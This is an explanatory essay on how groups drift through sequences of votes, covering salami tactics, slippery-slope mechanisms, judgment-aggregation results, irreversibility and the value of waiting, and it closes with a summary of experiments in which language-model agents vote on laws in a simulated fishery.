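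Maass follows two campaigns in detail. In 1810, President James Madison sent an agent to encourage revolt in Spanish West Florida. Rebels took the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. In 1812, 70 Georgians and nine Floridians seized a border town and Amelia Island in East Florida. Madison disowned the agent who had gathered them, but told Georgia's governor not to force them to give the land back. Mobile surrendered without a fight in 1813. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson captured every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine, supposedly against orders. Spain was losing its South American empire and could find no European ally, so it ceded Florida in 1819.

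In the other campaign, Russia separated Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in 2008 and annexed Crimea in 2014, without provoking a military response from the United States. Russia did face sanctions over Ukraine, but Maass thinks it must have expected them. A state may accept punishment if its gains are large enough and nobody is likely to reverse them. Maass wrote this before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which was no longer a limited step.

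Maass chose both cases because they fit the model's setting, so they show how slicing can work but not how often it does. Both also involve dividing the demand, and neither tests whether a planner can keep winning majorities from voters who are losing overall.

### Resisting early and drawing a line

One defence against salami tactics is to refuse the first slice. In a study of labour markets, the economist Saint-Paul describes when people might do this. A government that cannot abolish job protection outright may abolish it only for new employees, and both employed and unemployed people may agree. But as the number of workers without protection grows, so does support for removing it from everyone else. Protected employees who foresee this may reject the first reform.

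The protected employees have to act while they still have a majority. In a workforce of 100 where ten of them leave each year and ten unprotected employees replace them, their majority ends after five years.

Resisting the first step can be a mistake, because that step may be a good one. A group that treats every modest proposal as the start of a campaign will reject some that would not have led to further demands. Altman and Lee's findings suggest that this suspicion would sometimes be wrong even in territorial disputes.

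Opponents can instead allow small changes up to a clear line. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman warns that a clear declared policy is "no panacea" against faits accomplis and says tripwires are often the best tool. A tripwire is a force too small to defend a place, stationed where an attacker cannot avoid it, so that an attack brings in a much larger force. He cites West Berlin during the Cold War as a precedent. He also notes that stationing a tripwire force can itself be a provocation, and that allied troops may not be enough.

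A tripwire works because it leaves the defender with less to decide after an attacker crosses the line. The residents with the garden could do something similar by paying a lawyer five units in advance to contest every application. Opposing a slice would then cost them nothing extra, and the developer would know it. This is worth doing if they would otherwise expect to lose more than one slice and the lawyer can usually win.

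A line of this kind does little against a planner who divides the opponents. At each step, the majority gains and so has no wish to defend the line. To protect themselves, the members who lose need either a binding agreement made before anyone knows who will lose first, or a single vote on the whole package.

### What the planner has to know

The developer can divide the demand without knowing much about individual votes. A rough estimate of how much the residents would lose by resisting is enough. If they would lose four units rather than the estimated five, a slice of three still goes through.

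To divide the opponents, the planner must predict how each group will vote. Suppose each step needs the support of two groups, and the planner predicts each group's vote correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, both groups vote as predicted 81% of the time, and three steps in a row succeed only 53% of the time. The planner can improve the odds by offering larger gains or courting extra supporters, but both cost money.

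The threat to switch majorities is the most demanding. Group C accepts a loss of five because it is sure that A and B will vote against it next year. If C thought the government had only an even chance of winning that vote, and that nothing would change otherwise, its expected loss from rejecting the plan would be three, so it would reject it. The threat therefore works only if the government can predict the votes and the threatened group believes the prediction.

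The government may not need to know who belongs to which group, though. In Dewatripont and Roland's companion paper, workers have private information about their opportunities elsewhere, and the government still wins majorities for plans that hurt them. A secret ballot doesn't hide how many people are likely to gain.

A planner who can propose again after a defeat can also learn from it. Maass points out that even a failed fait accompli may reveal what a rival cares about and how hard it will fight. In a committee, the count on a failed motion shows how many more votes the next version needs.

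## Slippery slopes: how one approval changes the next vote

In a *slippery slope*, approving one step makes a group more likely to approve a later, unwanted step, because the first step may make the next one cheaper, shift members' opinions or bring in new voters. This can happen without anyone planning it. A developer who takes a garden one slice at a time, by contrast, doesn't need the residents to change their minds.

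Even unanimous voting fails to prevent drift when each approval changes what members want next. Suppose three colleagues decide how many days a week they must all work in the office. They start at zero, and each would like one day. But each gets used to whatever the rule is and soon wants one day more. They vote unanimously to go from zero to one, then to two, then to three. Judged by their original preferences, all three are worse off than when they started, because three days is two days away from their favourite and zero was only one day away.

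The colleagues are content with three days and would vote against going back. Whether this is a problem depends on why their preferences changed.

### Cameras on street lamps

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) describes several ways one decision can lead to another. He treats any case as a slippery slope if decision A, which a person might like, makes it materially more likely that others will take decision B, which that person opposes. B need not be a larger version of A. A clear line between the two offers little protection if other voters would rather draw it elsewhere.

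His main example is a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. Option 0 is no cameras, option A is cameras whose tapes the police soon record over, and option B adds face recognition and a permanent archive. Any change needs 55% of the vote.

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst | From 0 to A | From A to B | From 0 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0, A, B | No | No | No |
| 18% | 0, B, A | No | Yes | No |
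| 14% | A, 0, B | Yes | No | No |
| 42% | B, A, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 60% | 42% |

A proposal to go straight from 0 to B fails, because 58% of voters prefer no cameras. But A passes with 56% of the vote, and B then defeats A with 60%. The 14% who voted for A because they wanted moderate surveillance end up with B, the option they like least.

The slope exists because of the voters in the second row, who think cameras cost too much but want as much use out of them as possible once the city has bought them. Their preferences are *multi-peaked*, meaning they like both extremes better than the option in between. With single-peaked preferences, A would be stable. In Volokh's comparison, 30% of voters want 0, 40% want A and 30% want B. The middle group can join the B supporters to pass A, then join the 0 supporters to stop B.

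The rankings in the table form a majority cycle like those in earlier sections, since 56% prefer A to 0, 60% prefer B to A and 58% prefer 0 to B. If preferences stayed the same, that 58% could vote to take the cameras down. But the 18% objected to the price, and taking the cameras down would not bring the money back. At most 40% would now vote to return to 0, so the group stays at B.

This case shows how two approved steps can take a group to a state that most of its members would have rejected. It isn't drift in the strict sense, though, because 42% of the voters get their favourite option.

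The moderate 14%, who want cameras (A) but not face recognition (B), could prevent the move to B by voting against A, which would then get only 42%. But this would block cameras that 56% of voters, including them, want. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases where a useful first step fails because some of its supporters fear the second. A constitutional right that rules out B can therefore make it easier to pass A. The city could also buy cameras that don't work with face-recognition software, so that moving to B would mean paying for cameras again.

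### Cheaper steps and awkward compromises

The voting figures in the table assume that some voters oppose cameras only because of the cost. If cameras were free, 60% of voters would want B, 20% would want only A and 20% would want neither. Three in ten of those who want cameras object to the cost, which leaves 42% for B before the city has bought any. Once the city has paid, those voters no longer object, and support for B rises to 60% without anyone changing their mind about surveillance.

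A first step can also make a second one easier by giving a government information, experience or legal powers. A register of gun owners would show the police which homes to search if guns were later banned, and might give them legal grounds for a search warrant. Volokh lists six routes by which registration could lead to confiscation, including changes in public attitudes and political momentum. He considers only two of them fairly plausible in this case, the two that make confiscation easier to carry out.

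A compromise can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to cost. In another of his examples, marijuana is legal and voters consider a ban. Some prefer no ban, but would rather have a strictly enforced ban than one that people openly ignore. A strict ban gets 50% of the vote, short of the 55% it needs. A lightly enforced ban gets 60% and passes. Strict enforcement then also gets 60%, because the voters who dislike unenforced laws now support it.

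Repeal would get only 50% of the vote, short of the required 55%. The city in the camera example couldn't recover its money, but here only the 55% rule prevents a return to the starting point. Such a threshold makes it as hard to leave the final outcome as it was to leave the starting point.

### Rules that reach further than intended

Groups often give reasons for their decisions, and those reasons can affect later cases. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman describe this reasoning as layered, with rules guiding individual decisions, theories guiding the choice of rules, and broader research programmes guiding the choice of theories. A slippery-slope argument predicts how a discussion will develop, so people need to know the rules and theories used in that discussion to judge the argument.

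Suppose a court allows a ban on racist insults because insults add little to political debate. As Volokh points out, the same reason could justify banning profanity or flag burning. A vaguer reason might cover more cases. The court could avoid this by choosing a narrower reason that applies only to bigoted insults, but later judges may find that distinction unconvincing and feel they must treat all insults alike.

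He shows how the votes might fall on a court of nine. Say four judges want to allow bans on all insults. Three want to protect all insults and regard a special rule for bigoted ones as the worst option. The other two want that special rule and, failing that, would protect all insults.

- Allowing bans on all insults at once fails, by five votes to four.
- Allowing bans only on bigoted insults passes, by six to three.
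- Extending this to all insults then passes, by seven to two.

Five of the nine would still prefer to protect all insults. But if just one of them feels bound by the court's earlier decisions, a proposal to return to that rule fails. Respect for precedent therefore changes the later vote, as the money spent on cameras did. Volokh thinks judges are especially prone to this kind of slope, because they have to justify their distinctions and may be less willing than legislators to accept a compromise that seems illogical.

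### Taking the law as a guide to what is right

A first step can also change what people think is acceptable. In 1979, the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a caller dialled. In 2001, Congress debated similar powers to track email addresses and visits to websites. Volokh noticed that most people on both sides argued about how closely the new powers resembled the old ones. Few asked whether the old powers were right, though the court had decided only that they were constitutional.

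One approval can change the outcome of the next vote by shifting only a few voters. Suppose 70 of 100 voters support proposal A, while 45 support proposal B and 55 oppose it. B would fail if the group voted on it first. But if A passes and six of B's opponents then conclude that anything similar to existing law must be acceptable, B passes by 51 votes to 49.

Someone with little time can reasonably take a law's existence as a sign that others have examined the question carefully. But if everyone does this, A's existence counts in favour of B even though nobody considered B when they approved A.

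### Costs that nobody bothers to oppose

People may let a change pass because it seems too small to fight, as with each slice of the garden. Suppose nine members each propose a project that is worth four units to its owner and costs every member one unit, including the owner. Nobody bothers to vote against a cost of one unit, so each project passes by one vote to none. By the end, every member has gained four units and paid nine, a net loss of five. This outcome requires neither a planner nor the bargains that Buchanan and Tullock's farmers had to make.

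In the earlier triangle example, indifference to tiny improvements would have protected the group, because each proposal needed the votes of members who gained very little. Here, a proposal needs only its owner's vote, and the members who could have stopped it are indifferent. Whether indifference protects the group therefore depends on whether a proposal passes or fails when most members don't care.

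Volokh adds that people may keep quiet about small changes to avoid seeming petty or extreme. A member who objects to one unit looks unreasonable, even if their real concern is the other eight.

### New voters and apparent winners

A group can also change its later decisions by changing who votes. Suppose a club of 100 members is split 55 to 45 against opening its bar late. The members vote to admit 20 neighbours, perhaps to share the rent, and 16 of the 20 want the bar open late. The proposal to open late now passes by 61 votes to 59, although most of the original members still oppose it.

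*Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, uses the right to vote as an example of how one decision can change who votes on the next. If noncitizen immigrants tend to favour more immigration, letting them vote may lead to policies that allow more of it. A first step can also shrink a group of voters. Burdensome gun registration might discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer gun owners to oppose later restrictions.

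*Political momentum* changes votes by changing what people believe about the strength of each side. Suppose 46 of 100 legislators support B and 54 oppose it, but some opponents care more about being on the winning side than about B. After A passes easily, five of them decide that A's backers are likely to win again and switch their votes, so B passes 51 to 49.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* notes that people who support A in principle may oppose it because of the momentum it could create. One remedy is to pass A as part of a compromise that gives each side something, so that neither looks like the clear winner.

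### Experiments on gradual change

Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, note that only a few lines of research have examined the psychology of slippery slopes. Some of this research concerns how people draw category boundaries. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, ran three experiments and concluded that people may reconsider where a category ends after placing something new in it. For example, someone who has come to regard cannabis as a legal drug may find it easier to put another drug in the same category.

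People were more likely to group the first and last items together when the two were more alike. A slippery slope is therefore more believable when the final outcome resembles the first step, and arguments that link a modest first step to something very different are weaker. According to Anderson et al., people in these experiments also judged slippery-slope arguments by how probable each step seemed.

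The experiment that most directly compared gradual and sudden change has not held up. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of how much money was in pictured jars that each held about $10. Half of them saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14, while the others saw the estimates rise to $14 by about 40 cents a round.

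Participants had a reason to be lenient because they received 4% of every estimate they approved. Each approval had a 10% chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was off by more than 10%. Approving a $14 estimate that would fail a check therefore still earned about six cents on average. In the last six rounds, when everyone saw the same inflated estimates, the gradual group reportedly approved 52% of them, compared with 24% in the other group.

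In a second study of 74 people, approval rates were 43% and 12% over two rounds. Participants then estimated the amounts themselves and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual increase estimated $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23. This suggested that the gradual increase had changed what people believed as well as what they would approve.

But in February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of its studies and that he never had access to the raw data. The reported percentages are therefore poor evidence that people accept gradual misconduct more readily.

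Other experiments have looked at people's own cheating. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which people cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions when their opportunities to cheat began small and gradually grew. The participants acted alone and for their own benefit, so it's unclear how far the result applies to members voting on a group's policy.

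### How strong the argument is

The strength of a slippery-slope argument depends on how likely each step is to lead to the next. If a bad outcome takes five further decisions, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten decisions at 90% each, it is about 35%. Every step can therefore sound convincing even when the final outcome probably won't happen. Rizzo and Whitman likewise say that one step makes the next more likely, but not necessarily highly likely, let alone inevitable.

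Multiplying can also make the danger look too small, because there may be several routes to the same outcome. If lower costs, changed opinions and new voters each had an independent 20% chance of bringing about B, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 49%.

A member's vote on A should depend on how much A raises the chance of B. Suppose a member would gain 5 units from A and lose 30 from B. If B has a 20% chance of passing without A and a 30% chance with it, A adds an expected loss of 3 units, so the member should support it. Someone who counted the whole 30% against A would put the expected loss at 9 and wrongly oppose it. Volokh points out that rejecting A could also make B more likely by angering voters.

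Historical examples are hard to interpret. Volokh mentions England, New York City and Australia as places where confiscation followed gun registration, but accepts that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it. The list also leaves out places that introduced registration and stopped there, and without them we can't tell how often registration leads to confiscation.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes a health official in Princeton who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. Her commission was then concerned with children's access to cigarette machines. It later banned smoking in restaurants, taverns and other public places. Her prediction was wrong, but that doesn't show that the earlier measure led to the ban, because attitudes to smoking might have changed anyway.

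Many first steps are worth the risk. Creating a police force could lead to a police state, and in some places it has, but people everywhere accept police forces because they need them. Volokh (2005) examined the claim that recognising same-sex marriage would make recognition of polygamy more likely, and explained why he still supported same-sex marriage.

Members rarely know the probabilities they would need for such calculations. Volokh suggests that it can be reasonable to oppose a minor proposal if the group promoting it is known to want something more extreme, because the promoters may know better than ordinary voters what the proposal would lead to. He admits that if everyone followed this rule of thumb, people might spend more time attacking a proposal's supporters than discussing the proposal.

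The philosopher David Enoch made a slippery-slope argument against slippery-slope arguments (Corner and Hahn, 2007, *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*). Critics worry that someone who accepts one such argument will accept the next, and eventually oppose all change. This objection has to pass the same test as any other slippery-slope argument. It is weaker if people can usually tell a likely chain of events from an unlikely one.

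### Learning or drift

A group may learn something that leads it to accept an outcome it would once have rejected. Judging that outcome by members' original preferences would then count an improvement as a failure.

One way to tell learning from drift is to ask what members would have chosen at the start, given their original aims and the facts they have since discovered. Suppose the three colleagues wanted to finish projects sooner, and found that each day in the office helped. If this evidence would have led them to choose three days at the start, they have learned. But if it would not have changed their minds, and they want three days only because they have got used to two, their preferences have drifted.

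It also helps to ask where the group would have ended up from a different starting point. A second team that began with five days in the office might find that the last two add nothing, and reduce its requirement to three. If groups with the same aims reach the same answer from opposite directions, they are probably responding to the evidence, whereas groups that become attached to whatever they already have will keep different policies.

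In the camera example, the final vote reflects no new opinion about surveillance. The 18% who switched would still have preferred a city that had never bought cameras. They may be right to vote for using equipment the city can't return, but their votes don't show that buying it was a good idea. The same applies to the club whose new members outvoted the old ones.

The distinction is harder to draw when members' aims change. People sometimes come to see that what they wanted was unfair, even though no fact about consequences would have persuaded them beforehand. A reason that also convinces people who haven't taken the first step is more trustworthy than one that appeals only to those who have. But some experiences are hard to appreciate before having them, so this test can reject good reasons.

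Learning can also harm some members. Volokh notes that a government gains experience by running a small programme, and voters may then trust it with a larger one. For example, voters who doubted that the state could manage school vouchers might support a much bigger scheme after a small trial went well. Someone who supported the trial but opposes the bigger scheme in principle would have helped to bring it about, even though the voters who changed their minds had good reasons.

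## Decisions that bind later ones and steps that cannot be undone

If every member prefers the starting state to the present one, a motion to go back should pass unopposed. The group can therefore remain in the present state only if something stops it from holding that vote or carrying out the result.

The simplest obstacle to reversing a decision is that the group can no longer restore the earlier state. A village that has sold its common land and spent the money can vote to have the land back, but the vote won't return it. The present state may even be the best one left, so members who compare only the remaining options would see nothing wrong with it.

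Rules about what members can propose can also stop a group from reversing its decisions. In the opening example, all three members end at −2 and would vote to repeal all three proposals together. But if the rules allow them to repeal only one at a time, members 1 and 2 vote to keep the first proposal because each gains a unit from it. A majority keeps each of the other two for the same reason.

A rule that repeal needs more votes than approval did cannot keep a group from going back if every member wants to, because they can meet any threshold. The rule can block repeal once a few members change their minds. If a group has 100 members, repeal needs 95 votes, and six members have grown used to the new arrangement and want to keep it, the other 94 cannot repeal it, although all 100 would have refused it at the start.

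Finally, earlier decisions can settle a later question by logic, whatever the members think about it.

### Votes on linked questions

Nehring and colleagues study groups that answer a series of linked yes-or-no questions by majority vote, in an order fixed beforehand. The group adopts the majority's answer to each question unless that answer contradicts its earlier ones, in which case it adopts the opposite answer.

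For example, suppose a committee of three will hire a contractor if, and only if, the contractor is qualified, affordable and available.

| | Qualified? | Affordable? | Available? | Hire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the three conditions first, each passes two to one, and the committee then has to hire a contractor no member wants. Reopening the earlier questions one by one doesn't help, because a majority still supports each answer.

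Nehring and colleagues use the four-option rankings from the first section. The group wants a complete ranking, so it has six pairs to compare. It first votes on *d* against *a*, *a* against *b*, and *b* against *c*. The first option in each pair wins two thirds of the votes, which gives the ranking *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* and settles the other three comparisons. The group now ranks *a* above *c* and *d* above *b*, though two thirds of the voters prefer the reverse in each case, and it ranks *d* above *c*, though every voter prefers *c* to *d*.

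If *c* was the status quo and the group adopts its top-ranked option, the group has drifted. But a group can overrule a unanimous answer without drifting, because members may dislike one part of the result and still prefer the result as a whole to the status quo.

### Why three linked answers are safe and four are not

The central theorem in *Unanimity Overruled* concerns *minimal inconsistent sets*. These are sets of answers that cannot all hold, but dropping any one answer makes the rest compatible. In the hiring example, the four answers "qualified", "affordable", "available" and "don't hire" form such a set.

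The theorem states that majority voting never overrides a unanimous answer, whatever the order of the votes and the members' opinions, if and only if no minimal inconsistent set has more than three answers.

If minimal inconsistent sets contain at most three answers, the group never overrules an answer that every member supports. Suppose it overrules a majority's answer. That answer must clash with earlier ones that majorities supported, because any answer the group was forced to give followed from those. Since the sets are limited to three, two of these earlier answers are enough to cause the clash. Any two majorities share at least one voter. That voter gave both earlier answers and holds consistent opinions, so must reject the answer that the group overruled.

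If the set has four or more answers, a group of three voters can end up rejecting an answer that all of them accept. Suppose each voter rejects a different one of the first three answers and accepts all the others. Each voter's views are consistent, because dropping any one answer makes the rest compatible. The first three answers then pass by two votes to one, and any others before the last pass unanimously. All three voters also accept the last answer, but it contradicts the ones already passed, so the group has to reject it.

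This is the overlap argument from the first section again, applied to answers instead of steps.

Many ordinary problems fail the test, including ranking four or more options, sorting four or more items into groups, dividing a budget among four or more claimants in small units, and filling a fixed number of seats from five or more candidates.

Suppose three managers are reorganising departments A, B, C and D. The first would merge A, B and C, the second would merge B, C and D, and the third would merge A with B and C with D. Majorities support merging A with B, B with C, and C with D, so all four end up in one department, although every manager wanted to keep A and D apart.

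Three members are filling two seats from five candidates, and all of them want Eve. One also wants Ann, another Ben and the third Cal. If they vote on Ann, Ben and Cal first, each of these candidates loses by two votes to one. That leaves only Eve and Dan for the two seats, although nobody wanted Dan.

A choice among many more than three options can still be safe if the members agree on some of the comparisons. For example, a town might compare two versions of a public project with no project at all, at many different levels of spending. Everyone agrees that, for any given version, having more money left over is better. Nehring and colleagues show that only the number of versions then matters, counting "no project" as one. The choice is safe with three versions, but failure becomes possible with four.

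### Orders that protect unanimous opinions

A good order of votes can sometimes prevent these failures. For rankings, Nehring and colleagues adapt the result by Shepsle and Weingast described earlier. The group first compares one option with all the others, which divides the others into those ranked above it and those ranked below it. The group then repeats the procedure within each part.

Suppose everyone prefers *c* to *d*, and the group begins with *a*. As with covering, if *d* wins a majority against *a*, then so does *c*, so *d* cannot be placed above *a* while *c* is placed below it. Either *c* and *d* are already in the right order, or they are on the same side of *a* and the same argument applies within that part.

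If the group starts with *a* in the example, *c* and *d* both beat it and *b* loses to it. The group then compares *c* with *d* and ends with the ranking *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*. If it starts with *b* instead, it ends with *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. The choice of first option therefore still affects who gets their way, but it cannot place *d* above *c*.

The same method works for sorting items into groups. If the managers first decide which departments belong with B, they merge A, B and C and leave D separate.

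When a group votes on a budget or committee seats step by step, any order of votes can lead to an outcome every member rejects, for some combinations of opinions. Suppose three members have to distribute 30 units among four projects. Each wants all the money for a different one of the first three, and nobody wants project 4. They vote in turn on whether projects 1, 2 and 3 should get anything. Each project is rejected by two votes to one, so project 4 receives all 30 units. Every member would have preferred to give ten units to each of the other three.

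Asking about project 4 first would prevent this, but the group has to choose the order before it knows which project nobody wants. If it asks about projects 4, 1 and 2 first and those turn out to be the favourites, project 3 gets everything.

The hiring committee has a similar problem. Voting on whether to hire before voting on the conditions would avoid the unwanted contractor, but it can force the committee to adopt a finding that every member rejects. Suppose member 3 thinks the contractor meets all three conditions, while members 1 and 2 keep their opinions. The committee votes against hiring, then finds the contractor qualified and affordable, each time by two votes to one. To be consistent, it must then declare the contractor unavailable, although all three members think the contractor is available. Voting on hiring first is probably still better, because a mistaken finding usually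 does less harm than a contract nobody wants.

Even the opening example can take this form. Suppose the group must rank all eight packages of the three proposals, and its ranking must be *separable*, meaning that if the group favours a proposal alongside one combination of the other two, it must favour that proposal alongside every combination. If the group first votes on whether to add each proposal to the other two, each addition passes because a majority gains from it. The group must then rank all three proposals above none, although every member prefers none. Nehring and colleagues report in the 2016 published version of their paper that when rankings must be separable, no order of votes can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences.

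All these results assume that members answer honestly and that the group requires its answers to be consistent. A group that is free to set aside its earlier answers can easily avoid an outcome that everyone dislikes.

### The value of waiting

No procedure can reverse a physical loss, so the group has to consider it before acting. Economists call the benefit of waiting in such cases *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and to work by Claude Henry in the same year.

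For example, a landowner can drain a marsh this year, next year or never. Draining it now earns 2 units this year. Next year, the drained land will either earn 10 or lose 8, with equal probability, and the landowner will learn which before deciding again.

| Choice | This year | Next year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wait, but ignore the news | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, and drain only if the news is good | 0 | 5 | 5 |

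Draining now looks profitable, and a landowner who forgets that information is coming would choose it over waiting. Taking the coming information into account raises the value of waiting by 4 units, the quasi-option value, and makes waiting the better choice.

The result depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. If the landowner could restore the marsh for free, draining now would be worth 7 units, with 2 from this year and an average of 5 from next year. Draining now would also be best if waiting would bring no news. If the first year's income were 5 units instead of 2, that income would justify giving up the chance to learn.

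Fisher and Hanemann (1985) say in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed new information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Under that assumption, expecting to learn more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible development. It is less clear whether to wait when people can learn only by developing the land.

### When a group can wait

Having the option to wait can leave a group worse off because a future majority will make the later decision, whereas someone deciding alone never loses by having the option, since they can always ignore it.

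Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study a group that can adopt an irreversible project now or vote on it again next year. Members know whether the project would benefit them this year, but not whether it would next year.

Suppose there are five members. In each year that the project is in place, each member either gains 24 units or loses 76, with equal probability. This year, three members would gain. If the project is adopted now, those three gain 24 this year but lose an average of 26 next year, for an expected total of −2. If this were the only vote, they would reject it.

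But if they wait, three or more members may gain next year and adopt the project then. Waiting would lose each member about 3.6 units on average, because those outvoted would lose so much. The three members therefore vote for the project now, to collect this year's gain before next year's possible losses. The other two can expect to lose 102 units each.

Every member now expects to be worse off, on average, than if the group had never adopted the project. The group drifted to this outcome in a single step, even though all five members looked ahead. If the project needed unanimous support in both years, nobody would have to fear next year's vote. Waiting would then be worth an average of 0.75 units to each member, and even this year's winners would prefer to wait.

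Messner and Polborn calculate which voting threshold works best on average when members have an even chance of benefiting and all ratios of gains to losses are equally likely. If the first vote is final, simple majority is best. If the group can wait, the best threshold is between about 64% and two thirds of the votes, and simple majority does worse than unanimity.

A higher threshold also helps good projects. Under simple majority, members who would lose from a good project this year may vote against it because they expect it to pass next year, when they might gain. A higher threshold makes it less likely to pass next year, so they have more reason to accept it now.

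Even with the best threshold, groups of more than five do worse on average than if they had to decide once and for all by simple majority. They can avoid this by requiring more votes next year than this year. Messner and Polborn doubt that such a rule would usually be practical, because people could disagree about whether a proposal was new or an old one under another name.

Making a project easier to undo does not remove the need for a higher threshold in their model, where repealing a project takes as many votes as adopting it. With 51 members, the best threshold is 34 votes if the project is permanent and rises to 36 or 37 if members will probably be able to undo it. When repeal is easy, members vote only on this year's gains and losses. When it is hard, they must consider whether they want the project in both years, which leads them to accept cheap projects and reject expensive ones.

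Messner and Polborn's result depends heavily on the assumption that this year's gains don't help predict next year's. They mention joining the euro as a decision where voters may learn more while their country stays out, and where leaving again may not be feasible. Their model fits less well when people already know whether they will gain or lose, as with job quotas. If members are certain that their gains or losses will continue, simple majority is best again.

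### Trials that members are afraid to start

Sometimes a group can learn about a reform only by trying it. Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, studies a group that can return to a safe alternative at any time by majority vote. Members who discover that the reform benefits them vote to keep it, and once they form a majority, the others can't end it. Strulovici calls this the *loser trap*.

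One of his examples is a community that shares its earnings equally and considers letting people choose their own work and keep what they earn. Nobody knows who has the talent to do well. If a majority turns out to be talented, the new system stays and the rest lose their share. If too few people discover a talent, the others may bring back the old system and frustrate those who were doing well.

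Such fears can lead a group to reject even a short trial that causes no losses itself. Suppose a reform would give each of three members a 20% chance of gaining 4 units and an 80% chance of losing 10, and a trial would reveal who gains. Someone deciding alone would try it, because they could keep the reform if they gained and drop it if they didn't, for an average gain of 0.8 units.

Under majority rule, the reform stays if at least two members gain. Each member has a 7.2% chance that the reform stays and they gain, and a 3.2% chance that it stays and they lose. But the loss is two and a half times as large as the gain, so the average result for each member is −0.032 units, and all three vote against the trial. If keeping the reform required unanimity, the average would be +0.032 units and all three would support the trial.

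This reform alone could never leave all three members worse off, because it stays in place only if two of them gain. Three such reforms could, if each trapped a different member. Each member would then gain 4 units twice and lose 10 once, which again leaves all three at −2.

Requiring unanimity to continue a reform is not always best, because it can end one that benefits nearly everyone. Strulovici shows that no fixed threshold is always best. In his main model, where gains from the reform appear over time, the group can get the best overall result by announcing in advance that the number of votes needed to continue will rise. A good reform should meet the rising threshold because it should produce more winners over time.

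Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, compared majority rule in the laboratory with a rule that allows no votes while the trial is under way. The second rule is best in theory for their model, but majority rule did better. Real voters may therefore be less reluctant to experiment than the theory predicts.

### Reversible steps that are irreversible together

Several steps that are each reversible can be irreversible together, so checking each step separately does not always protect a group. Suppose an association keeps its membership records both on paper and in a database. If it destroys the paper copies, it can print new ones from the database, and if it deletes the database, it can retype the records from the paper. If it does both, it cannot recover the records.

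Before the first vote, a report on either step could truthfully describe it as reversible. Once the group has taken the first step, however, the second becomes irreversible. Members therefore need to ask whether they could undo a step given everything they have already done.

The same problem can occur over a longer series. Suppose ten streams feed a lake, and its fish need at least seven of them to survive. Each diversion is worth 3 units to every member of the council, and the fish are worth 40. Any single diversion is harmless and reversible. If the council judges each proposal as though the other nine streams were still flowing, it will approve all ten unanimously. Every member then gains 30 units but loses 40, and reopening the streams would not bring back the fish.

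A council that knows the limit and counts the earlier diversions will stop after three. If it relies on warning signs instead, they may come too late. For example, if the damage takes three years to appear and the council diverts one stream a year, it approves the fourth diversion in year 4 and sees the effect in year 7, when it has already diverted seven streams.

The votes needed for repeal can run out in the same way. Suppose restoring the starting state takes 60 votes in a group of 100, and each step leaves another 15 members unwilling to go back. Support for going back falls to 85 votes after the first step, 70 after the second, and 55 after the third, when the group can no longer return. Any one of these steps alone would have left 85 votes, enough for repeal.

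## What has been observed in groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending messages or spending money. An *agent collective* is a group of such agents that makes binding decisions together, by vote or another joint procedure. Researchers can run the same vote in such a group hundreds of times with one detail changed, which they could not do with a parliament.

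No published experiment appears to have shown drift in the strict sense, meaning a series of approved steps that leads to a state every agent ranks below the start. Parts of the process appear in three studies in which agents vote on rules that then bind them. Other studies show how agents' views shift when they talk to one another, which could change their later votes. Several of these studies use "drift" for any gradual change, and their "goal drift" and "memetic drift" require neither votes nor an outcome that everyone rejects.

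### A fishery that makes its own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulated lake that five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short has to use its savings, and if these run out, it leaves the game for good. The fish that remain after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

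After the harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters the results. If a majority approves the law, it runs in every later round.

The lake has three versions. The first can supply 50 units a round indefinitely, and the five agents need only 35. The second shrinks until it supplies 32.5, so the agents must save during the early rounds. The third shrinks until it supplies 28, enough for four agents but not five.

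Rehm ran each version with eight models from four developers, five times per model, both with and without lawmaking. The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving.

| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

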